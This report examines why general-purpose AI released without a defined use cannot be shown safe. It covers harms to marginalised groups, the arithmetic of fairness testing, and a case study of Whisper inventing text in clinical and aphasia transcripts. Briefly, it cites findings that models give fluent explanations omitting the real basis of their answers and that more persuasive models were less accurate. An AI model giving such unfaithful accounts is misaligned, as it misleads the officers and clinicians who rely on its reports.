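# General-purpose AI without a defined use: the safety argument, the documented harms to marginalised groups, and the proposed rules

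## What a general-purpose AI system is and what counts as a documented harm

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can carry out many tasks. The most familiar examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can draft a letter, translate it, write computer code or answer a question about a rash. Companies usually release them without saying what tasks, settings or users they are for. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies.

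Critics argue that nobody can test a general-purpose AI system for safety the way engineers test an aircraft part or a medical device, because nobody has defined what it is for. They also argue that its failures do the most harm to people who are already disadvantaged. To assess either claim, readers need to know how these systems differ from older ones and what would count as evidence that one has harmed someone.

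### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Most older AI systems are narrow, meaning that developers build and test each one for a single specified task. Suppose the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The developers gather many pairs of photographs and label each pair with the right answer. They hold back some pairs for testing and train the system on the rest, gradually adjusting its internal numbers to bring its answers closer to the labels. Then they run the finished system on the held-back pairs and count the mistakes. If it gets 200 of 10,000 pairs wrong, its error rate is 2%. The developers can also calculate the rate for each group. If 75 of those mistakes were among 7,500 pairs of lighter-skinned faces and 125 were among 2,500 pairs of darker-skinned faces, the error rates would be 1% and 5%, a difference the overall rate does not show.

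Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on AI in policing, argue that developers do much of the safety work on a narrow AI system in the course of building it. A developer cannot train the system without first deciding what counts as a right answer. Good labelled data and specialist engineers are also scarce, so fairly few narrow systems reach operation, and regulators have some hope of keeping up with them. Relins and Birks argue that someone can count a narrow system's errors, but they do not claim that narrow systems are therefore safe, and they cite several that were not.

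Developers train a general-purpose model without a particular task in mind. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, then run a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns a broad range of patterns from these examples. A second stage refines it, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and partly by rewarding correct answers in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check them. The developers never have to list what their customers will use the model for. Customers supply the task later in a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. A model that drafts emails will also summarise a witness statement or sort reports about children at risk if somebody asks it to.

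A new use therefore takes one sentence of instruction, where it once required a project of labelling, training and testing. A police force could still test the model by collecting a few thousand old reports, having experienced officers sort them, and comparing the model's sorting with theirs. But it can now start using the model without doing any of this, which it could not do with a system it had to build.

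An AI model is what comes out of training, and an AI system is the product people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes the same distinction. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. A general-purpose AI system is a product that is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

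A company can also use a general-purpose model to build a tool with one job, such as writing up meetings. Relins and Birks want governments to treat that tool as general-purpose however narrow it looks, because it keeps the biases the model learned. The Act instead defines a general-purpose system by what the product can do. It seems fair to call such a tool narrow once somebody has tested it for its one job, but not just because it has a tailored interface. The category's boundaries are unclear in any case. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because scientists can adapt it to many tasks, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) excludes self-driving cars as narrow.

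The other distinction is between provider and deployer. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work; the Act exempts people who use one for private purposes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the hypothetical example of OpenAI building a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. Under the Act, the insurer could also be a provider if the chatbot goes into service under its name. The insurer knows who its customers are and what they ask about, and could document this. When someone at home asks ChatGPT about a rash, OpenAI is the only company involved, so no separate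 deployer can describe the setting.

### A defined use has a task and a setting

A defined use is a written statement of what a system is for, precise enough to test the system against. It has to name the task and describe where the system will run, whose speech or records it will handle, and what other people will do with the output. Lawyers and engineers have their own terms for much the same thing. In the AI Act, "intended purpose" covers the context and conditions of use as well as the use itself. Safety engineers call the conditions in which a system should work its "operational design domain". They use it as the basis for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

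Speech recognition shows why a task alone doesn't define a system's use. Turning speech into text is a clear task with a simple standard measure, the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives speech transcription as an example of a task narrow enough to keep a model out of the general-purpose category. Yet a company can sell a speech recogniser without defining the setting in which it will be used. One buyer may use it to caption films, another to score job interviews, and a third to transcribe doctors' dictation. A wrong word in a caption is a nuisance, but the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that errors in medical dictation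 include wrong drug names and doses, and that error rates are higher for accented speech.

A chatbot has no defined task or setting, and evidence about one use carries over poorly to another. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models for bias in nine areas of application, giving more weight to areas where a biased answer would do more damage. The models were not consistently fair across areas. Those that work through intermediate steps before answering did better in medical decision support and worse in education, so testing them only on medical questions would have given a misleading picture of their fairness in education.

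A system that works as its makers intended can hurt people solely because of where they put it. Hoffmann calls this "integration harm". Amazon's product search, for example, is meant to show customers popular and relevant goods. Auditors found that when people searched for common vaccine-related terms, it ranked products that misinform about vaccines above products with accurate information. The search might well have passed a test of whether it returned popular products.

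### Kinds of harm, and who is marginalised

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) provides the most widely used vocabulary for these harms. It reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five kinds. One is damage to society at large, such as the spread of false information. The other four fall more directly on particular people and groups.

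Allocative harm is the loss of resources or opportunities, as when a system that ranks job applicants puts men's CVs ahead of everyone else's. Quality-of-service harm means that a product works worse for some people than for others. In one test, commercial speech recognisers had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Representational harm is a demeaning or distorted portrayal of a group. For example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that online searches for Black-identifying first names brought up a larger share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for white-identifying ones. Shelby and colleagues' fourth kind, interpersonal harm, includes invasions of privacy and injuries that other users inflict through a system. In one case, a woman who had left a controlling boyfriend found that the air conditioning in her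 car was switching off as she drove. Customer support told her that a second person had connected to the car through its app.

These kinds of harm overlap. A speech recogniser that garbles an applicant's recorded interview gives worse service, and if the employer relies on the transcript, the applicant may miss out on the job. The list is also incomplete for children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, took its broad categories from Shelby and colleagues and one other taxonomy, but had to add types of harm missing from lists drawn up with adults in mind, including sexual exploitation and compulsive use.

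Shelby and colleagues describe marginalised communities as those that face structural forms of social exclusion. For safety, the most important consequence of that exclusion is that people in these groups have less power to avoid a harm, contest it or recover from it. Whether someone is marginalised in this sense depends on the context. An engineer who speaks English as a second language loses little when a car's speech recogniser mishears an address, but is far more exposed to harm when an employer scores interviews automatically. Commercial recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately in such interviews, and the applicant may never see the transcript.

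The risk of harm can vary even within one marginalised group, such as disabled people. *DisaBench* (2026), a test written with disabled people, collected 525 responses from three language models. Prompts about vision produced harmful answers at nearly three times the rate of prompts about neurodivergence and learning. The words that give offence also differed between communities and changed over time, so no universal list of harmful terms would work. A provider that has not said where its product will be used cannot work out in advance who will be vulnerable there.

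Making these systems also harms poor communities, through exploitative data-labelling work and through data centres that use water and fuel and produce waste. The subject here, however, is harm from deployment.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a system harms people comes in three grades. The first is a disparity measured in a test, as when researchers play a clinic's speech recogniser recordings of patients with different accents and find more errors for some accents than for others. The second is an error in live use, as when a nurse opens a real patient's file and finds a dose that the doctor never dictated. The third is an injury to an identified person, as when a particular patient takes the wrong dose and falls ill. Injury here also includes the loss of money, liberty or legal rights. The system must also have caused the injury; Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only where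 the damage is directly linked to the system's behaviour.

The error rates of 0.35 and 0.19 show that the recognisers served Black speakers much worse on the test recordings, but they do not establish that anyone was injured. For a Black patient to be harmed, a clinic must use one of those recognisers, it must get an important word wrong, the doctor must miss the error, and somebody must act on the faulty record. Each step is easy to imagine, but the test did not measure any of them.

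A reassuring test result is no more reliable. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of models that take actions on a user's behalf, is based on the observation that a model can treat two groups alike in its statements about them but differently in its actions.

Some researchers would object that worse service is already an injury, even if it never leads to a wrong dose. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) reviews work in which misrecognition functions as a microaggression, a small slight that wears people down. In one study, older Black adults looking for health information responded to recognition failures by changing how they spoke or by falling silent, and came to distrust the technology. The objection is a good one, but the evidence for it came from studying people who had used the systems, and error rates alone could not have provided it.

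Counts of AI "incidents" blur these differences. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that other bodies define the term differently. For example, the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, includes alleged harms and near misses. Hoffmann notes that most of the attacks on AI systems recorded there took place in experiments and hurt nobody in the real world. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examines 1,901 incidents. One of its labels, for a system "working worse for some groups, harming them", combines a disparity with its consequence, so the total is not a count of injuries.

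An injury is not better evidence than a test in every way, though. A good test gives a rate, and if it varies only the speaker's group, it also isolates the cause. A single patient's injury proves that the harm can happen but doesn't show how often.

Records of harm are also incomplete, probably most of all for marginalised groups. Hoffmann acknowledges that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism and is skewed towards stories that catch attention. Companies' own monitoring also misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms come to light only if the person affected complains. Someone who does not know that software transcribed their interview, or who cannot afford a dispute with a public office, is unlikely to complain, so the absence of a record is weak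 evidence that nobody was harmed.

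## The argument that a system with no defined use cannot be shown to be safe

Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against written airworthiness requirements, and the approval does not carry over to a different kind of aircraft. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) contrasted this practice with the release of general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which had no operational envelope, meaning stated limits on where and how they would run. Khlaaf wrote that this had made evaluating their risks "intractable", because they had so many possible applications, each with its own risks.

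*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than anything yet seen. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can appropriately test an undefined system for safety. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they want researchers to concentrate on well-defined and well-scoped systems. They are writing about AGI rather than the chatbots now on sale, but their reasoning applies to any product whose provider has not defined its use.

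Gebru and Torres also claim that the goal of building AGI has roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement. The engineering argument does not depend on that history. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also calls for specific engineering goals in place of AGI. Its reasons concern what makes good science and who gets to set research goals.

Relins and Birks explain the problem in the most detail. Official guidance on AI in public services asks for accuracy, control of bias, explainability and accountability. They argue that developers of narrow systems had workable ways to pursue all four, but that these methods become unreliable when the task is open-ended.

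Put together, these works support an argument in six steps:

1. A claim that a system is safe holds only for stated conditions of use.
2. Providers release general-purpose systems without stating those conditions.
3. General benchmarks cannot take the place of tests under those conditions.
4. So nobody can show before release that such a system is safe.
5. Nobody should use a system where it could badly hurt people until someone has shown that it is safe there.
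6. The failures nobody tested for fall most heavily on groups that the data and the tests leave out.

### A safety claim holds for stated conditions

The idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, comes from self-driving cars. For a car, these include the type of road, the speed limit and the weather. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so a highway test in clear weather is evidence of safety only in those conditions.

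Khlaaf adapts the idea to AI in general. Assessors describe a system under five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (the training data or the interface, for example), protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the organisation's assets. They look for hazards that arise from combinations of these factors, then rate each hazard for severity and likelihood. In Khlaaf's example, a skin-cancer classifier whose training images under-represent some groups is used on a patient who is not white, which creates a greater risk of a missed cancer. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. The developers would then reduce the risk, perhaps by adding training images or restricting the product's use, and rate it again.

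Assessors can find this hazard because they know whose skin the product will examine. A chatbot may receive photographs of rashes, contracts and homework, and Khlaaf would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

A safety case turns such work into an argument. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) ties each case to one application and one described setting, and requires evidence for its claims. For a syringe pump, engineers might start from a hazard such as the wrong dose rate, trace it to possible causes such as a sticking valve, and show how the design controls each one. Regulators can then use the case to decide whether to approve the product.

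The same machine needs a different safety case when it is used in a different setting. McDermid and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

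Defining a system's use is only the first step in showing that it is safe. Khlaaf warns that a system can work as its makers intended and still be unsafe, because what they intended may itself cause harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach the same premise by considering misuse. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, can look just like an ordinary work email about a deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which a model asked to write the email never receives. A provider could make a model refuse all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a question about safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context.

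Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the place of use. O'Keefe thinks blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed some exceptions. They want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

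O'Keefe is right about this, but the premise still holds. A model that reliably refuses one dangerous kind of request carries less risk wherever it is used, but a hospital cannot tell from those refusals how often the model gets a drug dose wrong. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report from a meeting of researchers, companies and civil society groups, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) describe a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. They still advise developers to consult safety benchmarks when choosing a model.

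Another objection is that safety engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will be used. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues accept that engineers do this but report from experience that it is difficult. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design.

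The motor is a useful precedent for providers who want to say something about safety before they know their customers. But the method depends heavily on a short list, such as the sensible positions for a motor in a car, which an engineer can write down in full. Nobody can do that for everything people will ask a chatbot to do.

### Who could supply the missing conditions

A laptop is also sold without a defined use, and nobody demands a safety case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a model nobody can misuse is as impossible as a computer nobody can use for bad things. François and colleagues compare AI to a hammer, which someone can use as a weapon or handle carelessly. If general tools are acceptable elsewhere, it seems odd to object to AI because it is general.

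The comparison works best for deliberate misuse, the main subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They say their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They think it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on flawed models for medical or legal advice.

A laptop also differs from a chatbot in that its maker specifies what the machine must do. The processor has to add correctly, whatever program is running. No provider can give a comparable specification for all the advice a chatbot may produce. When a company builds a computer into a syringe pump, engineers assess the pump. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets the advice directly, with no further product for engineers to assess.

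The critics have more trouble with the reply that deployers can define the use themselves. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters can specify that use, describe its wards and patients, and test the model on its own records. Khlaaf's method allows for this, because many organisations that use AI took no part in developing it. McDermid and colleagues sketch a way to divide the safety case. One part would cover the general model, using evidence from evaluations and from red teaming, in which experts try to make the model fail. A second would cover a model trained and tested for the specific purpose, and a third would cover the wider system around it, including human oversight. An ethical argument would weigh the remaining risks against the benefits. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which comes from the same York centre, also proposes a whole-system safety case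 for both narrow and general-purpose AI.

Relins and Birks doubt that deployers can do their share. A police force that rents access to a commercial model cannot inspect its internals. It will find little earlier research on its intended task, and results from other uses carry over poorly. When the provider changes the model, the force's own results may no longer hold. They argue that hiring experts doesn't solve the problem, because the field has no agreed criteria for them to apply and few people have practical experience of resolving these questions.

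That last point is too sweeping, because the choices of experienced officers supply the criteria for a task such as sorting reports into categories. Relins and Birks's argument is stronger for long written analyses, and for small organisations that lack the staff and records for a proper trial. The reply also fails for the person at home with a rash, because there is no deployer to define the use.

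### What general benchmarks miss

Providers test general-purpose models before release. Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The critics claim that good results on benchmarks do not establish that a model is fit for a particular job.

Relins and Birks start with accuracy, arguing that a summary of a witness statement, unlike a face match, has no single right answer. A summary can also mislead by leaving out a crucial fact, even if every sentence is true. They add that even easily checked work can be flawed, citing a 2025 study by Rein in which computer code written by models was often unfit for use even after it passed automatic tests.

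This problem comes more from the form of the output than from the generality of the model. If a general-purpose model has to choose one of five categories, testers can count its mistakes. If it writes a summary, they could list the facts the summary must contain and count the omissions. This is slower, and experts may disagree about the list, but testers who know what the summary is for can start writing one.

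Bias is also harder to find in prose. A language model may describe one person's behaviour as "aggressive" and the same behaviour in someone from another ethnic group as "distressed", and measuring error rates will not reveal the difference. Relins and Birks also cite Bai and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that models which passed standard bias tests still associated race with criminality and weapons. Those associations measurably affected later decisions. Relins and Birks conclude that such bias resists statistical detection, but Bai and colleagues did detect it, using indirect tests borrowed from psychology. Their result better supports the conclusion that the usual benchmarks are the wrong tests.

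Developers of narrow systems can explain a prediction by varying one input at a time to see which ones change it. A general-purpose model will also generate a fluent explanation of its own answer. Turpin and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Relins and Birks cite, found that such explanations often left out the factors that had determined the answer. An officer who reads a well-reasoned justification for a risk rating therefore cannot assume that it gives the real basis. Testers can still vary the inputs of a general-purpose model, for instance by changing only the name in a report, but they need to know which reports and decisions to test.

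The fourth property, accountability, depends on people being able to judge a system's output. An officer can easily see that a risk score is one piece of information to weigh against others, but a written analysis resembles a colleague's work, and readers may take good prose as a sign of good reasoning. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The experiments concerned political persuasion, so they do not show that police summaries have the same fault, but they are a good reason not to judge a summary by how convincing it sounds.

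Safety tests have similar limits. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers in traditional industries may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. In evaluations of general-purpose models, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) had success rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude from this gap that the models are unacceptable. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the context of use, which the developers' safety frameworks largely leave out.

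### How many outputs a test would need

Khlaaf's word "intractable" is partly about numbers, and a worked example gives a sense of them. Suppose that reviewers can mark every output of a chatbot right or wrong. The provider wants to know whether the chatbot makes more mistakes for one group of people than for another, and it wants to notice if the true error rates are 1.0% and 1.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal (the significance level). It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the power of the test). The usual formula for the number of outputs per group is:

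n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. For rates of 0.010 and 0.015, the formula gives about 7,750 outputs per group.

For 20 tasks and 10 groups, the provider would need 20 × 10 × 7,750 outputs, or 1.55 million. If reviewers spent two minutes on each, they would need about 52,000 hours, which is roughly 30 years of full-time work for one person. Comparing each of nine groups with the tenth on 20 tasks would also take 180 comparisons, and about nine of them would falsely show a difference even if the chatbot served everyone equally well. A standard correction for these false alarms would multiply the number of outputs needed by about two and a half.

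A large provider could afford such a test, but 20 tasks are a tiny part of what people do with a chatbot, and the provider would have to repeat the work for each new model. The main obstacle is that the list of tasks has no natural end.

The burden falls sharply once somebody narrows the question:

| What the test covers | Error rates it can tell apart | Outputs to mark |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 10 groups | 1.0% and 1.5% | 1,550,000 |
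| 1 task, 10 groups | 1.0% and 1.5% | 77,500 |
| 1 task, 10 groups | 1.0% and 2.0% | about 23,200 |
| 1 task, 2 groups | 1.0% and 1.5% | 15,500 |

The most useful way to reduce the amount of testing is to test only deployed uses. A clinic that uses a model for discharge letters does not need to know how it marks essays. Testers can also use a coarser test, but then they must decide how large a disparity they are willing to miss.

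A more efficient design gives the model the same text twice, changing only the detail that indicates the person's group, such as a name. In the best case, where every error on one version also occurs on the other, about 1,570 pairs would be enough to detect the same difference. This works only if testers can change that detail without changing anything else. Software could do some of the marking, but people would then have to check the software. Pooling similar tasks would reduce the work further, but it is risky because Mekky and colleagues found that a model's fairness in one field was a poor guide to its fairness in another.

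### "Not shown safe" is a weaker claim than "unsafe"

The premises support the claim that nobody has shown a system to be safe for a particular use until somebody has defined that use and tested the system in it. They do not support the stronger claim, which critics of general-purpose AI sometimes seem to make, that a system with no defined use can never be safe. An untested chatbot may happen to harm none of its users, just as an untested bridge may stand for a century.

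Khlaaf holds something close to the weak claim. Khlaaf calls the general problem intractable but, in the same paper, rejects the idea that anyone must first evaluate these models for all conceivable tasks, and proposes to assess them one application at a time. Relins and Birks seem to make a stronger claim when they trace the failures to the technology's architecture, but they would let police forces use a general-purpose model once there is enough evidence about the specific task, and they call that standard achievable. Gebru and Torres's statement concerns undefined systems, so it no longer applies once a system has a defined use.

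One kind of safety case tries to avoid the need for a defined use by showing that the model is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. McDermid and colleagues question how strong this argument from inability can be when nobody fully understands the model. The argument is also about catastrophes, such as help with making weapons. It does not rule out harm to the patient, because a model needs very little ability to put the wrong drug into a letter.

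### Caution, human review and the "high stakes" label

Even the weak claim supports a recommendation only if the critics add a rule about the burden of proof. Under that rule, those who want to use a system that could badly hurt people must first show that it is safe. Aviation and medicine already largely work this way. Relins and Birks apply the rule to policing and want forces to wait until there is evidence of safety.

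They anticipate the reply that all AI involves uncertainty and that organisations have long managed it with procedures. They answer that this uncertainty is of a different kind. A face-matching system has a published error rate and a research literature on its typical failures. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence reports for a police force has neither. This answer is fair, but it leaves out the people whom the model would replace or assist. A tired officer's summary has no published error rate either, and might be worse than the model's. To find out, the force would have to give the officer and the model the same reports and compare their summaries, and it would need a defined use to do that.

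Many organisations try to avoid the problem by having a person check the output. Relins and Birks think this works for narrow systems because the person and the system do different jobs. The system produces a score of known accuracy, and the officer adds context and makes the decision. When a general-purpose model writes the analysis itself, the officer can find a mistake only by knowing or working out the correct analysis. If officers do this properly, they repeat the work the model was supposed to save, and if they don't, the check does little to catch mistakes. Relins and Birks therefore call it incoherent to promise both the full time saving and the full protection of human judgement.

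The reasoning is strongest for omissions. An officer who reads a summary of twelve reports about a child cannot notice that an injury is missing without opening the reports. The reasoning is weaker for names, dates and quotations, which a reviewer can check against the source faster than they could write the summary. So human review may save some time and catch some errors. A force can measure how many it catches by planting known mistakes in test summaries and counting how many the reviewers find.

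Another common policy is to keep general-purpose AI out of "high-stakes" decisions and allow it elsewhere. Relins and Birks object that the stakes depend on where an output goes within an organisation. A summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later rely on it to decide whether a child needs protection. Software that ranks incoming reports may give low priority to a type of crime that mostly affects one community. Uses that look safe individually also add up. If every officer drafts reports with the same model, the model may influence much of what the force knows.

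They suggest that treating all policing as high-stakes would be reasonable. This would end arguments about the threshold, but it would put a model that drafts the staff rota under the same rules as one that summarises child-protection files. A more precise remedy is for the defined use to include everyone who will read the output and what they will decide with it. The force would then test the incident summary as something supervisors rely on, and would have to test it again if another department started using it.

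### Whom the tests leave out

The last premise is about who is harmed by failures that nobody has looked for. Khlaaf includes protected characteristics in the operational design domain because most of the harms researchers have identified from machine-learning models fall disproportionately on protected groups.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate in a small group. Suppose that a group makes up 1% of a chatbot's users and gets wrong answers 5% of the time, while everyone else gets them 1% of the time. The overall error rate is 1.04%, barely higher than the rate for everyone else. To collect 7,750 outputs from this group by sampling users at random, testers would need about 775,000 outputs. They could recruit members of the group directly at far lower cost, but only if they had thought of the group beforehand. A provider that has not said who its product is for has no list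 of groups to start from.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined which people researchers consider. They analysed 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They used language models to sort the papers by subject, based on titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

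Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only incidentally. None named Black or African-diaspora communities. None of the 91 papers on evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, a category that includes biased and unfair outputs, made race a substantial topic. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11.3% of the safety papers, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers.

This result follows partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, focusing on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and classified most work on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers focused on race, whatever their category. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. They gave the models only titles and abstracts, so a safety paper that discusses race only in its later pages would not count.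 The labels seem fairly reliable. A second language model agreed almost perfectly on which papers named Black communities, although human checks found that the study had missed a few.

The findings about method are more directly relevant to testing. Of the safety papers, 93.8% used automated metrics, but only 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% used audits. Among the 77 papers that named Black communities, all in the ethics category, 19% used evidence from deployed systems and 14% used audits.

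These figures cover published research, and companies may run tests they do not publish. The figures are good evidence that safety researchers seldom examine how systems treat Black people, but weaker evidence about other marginalised groups, which Silva and Oduro did not count in the same way. They cannot show that untested failures fall most heavily on the people left out of the research. To establish that, researchers have to study systems in use and record who receives incorrect transcripts, bad advice or wrong decisions.

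## Whisper: a general speech recogniser used in clinics

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that could transcribe recorded speech in 99 languages. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Its licence lets anyone download it, alter it and sell products built on it, with no limits on whose speech they transcribe or where. Whisper has only one task, so it is not a general-purpose model as the European Commission understands the term, but it has no defined setting for its use. It is still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month of one version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

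*OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, an Associated Press investigation (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), reported that OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" and in decisions where inaccurate text could lead to "pronounced flaws in outcomes". Hospitals were using it anyway, through other companies' products. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, had fine-tuned Whisper (trained it further) on medical language and built a tool that transcribed and summarised consultations. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits.

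Nabla told the reporters that it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. Clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But the tool erased the recording, so nobody could later compare a doubtful sentence with what the patient had said.

Burke and Schellmann do not describe a patient harmed by an invented sentence, but such a case would have been hard to find because visits are confidential and recordings are erased. Their evidence of errors in live use comes from outside medicine. A researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and a developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These are individual accounts, and both people may have had unusually difficult audio.

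### What the tests of 2023 found

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured the fault on recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Aphasia is a language disorder that makes speaking harder and often follows a stroke. The 437 people recorded, some with aphasia and some without, talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group. Schellmann worked on both this study and the Associated Press investigation, so the two are not independent.

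The researchers ran the audio through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, to avoid checking every transcript by ear. They expected invented words to change between runs and correctly transcribed words to stay much the same. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added dipping sticks in egg wash. They picked out transcripts that differed by several words between runs and were longer than the actual speech, then reviewed them by hand. This method misses any invention that comes out the same both times, so their count is probably too low.

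They found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Over the two runs, these segments produced 312 faulty transcripts, of which the researchers judged 38% harmful, or about one in 220 of all transcripts. Some contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes (19%). Others contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses (13%), or phrases typical of video presenters and links to websites (8%). When one speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper transcribed this correctly but added several sentences that nobody had spoken, including the claim that "he killed a number of people".

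Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, gender, race and education (1.8% against 1.1%). This is evidence of the first grade, a disparity measured in a test. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that an employer could, for example, reject an applicant because of violent words Whisper invented in an interview transcript, but they did not study any such case. Deaf people face a further risk because they may rely on Whisper's captions and cannot hear that a captioned sentence was never spoken.

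The researchers also ran the 187 segments through speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. The errors were therefore avoidable on these recordings. The test is weaker evidence that the other systems never invent text, because the researchers had chosen these segments because Whisper had failed on them.

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Nine of the 12 came from speakers with aphasia. In a random sample of 250 segments from the whole collection, the researchers found one new case of invented text. The update clearly helped on these recordings, but the numbers are too small to show whether it helped both groups equally.

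### Why the model writes when nobody is speaking

Whisper has an encoder, which converts sound into numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers and the words it has already produced to choose the next word. The decoder is in effect a language model, so when the sound carries little information, it can continue with whatever text is likely.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, trace the problem to the training data. Nobody checked the 680,000 hours by hand, so silence or music may have come with unrelated text, and the model learned to connect the two. That would explain why "thank you for watching" appears so often in transcripts of audio where nobody says it. Whisper has a built-in check that discards text when the model both rates speech as unlikely and has low confidence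 in its words, but invented sentences often pass because the model produces them with high confidence.

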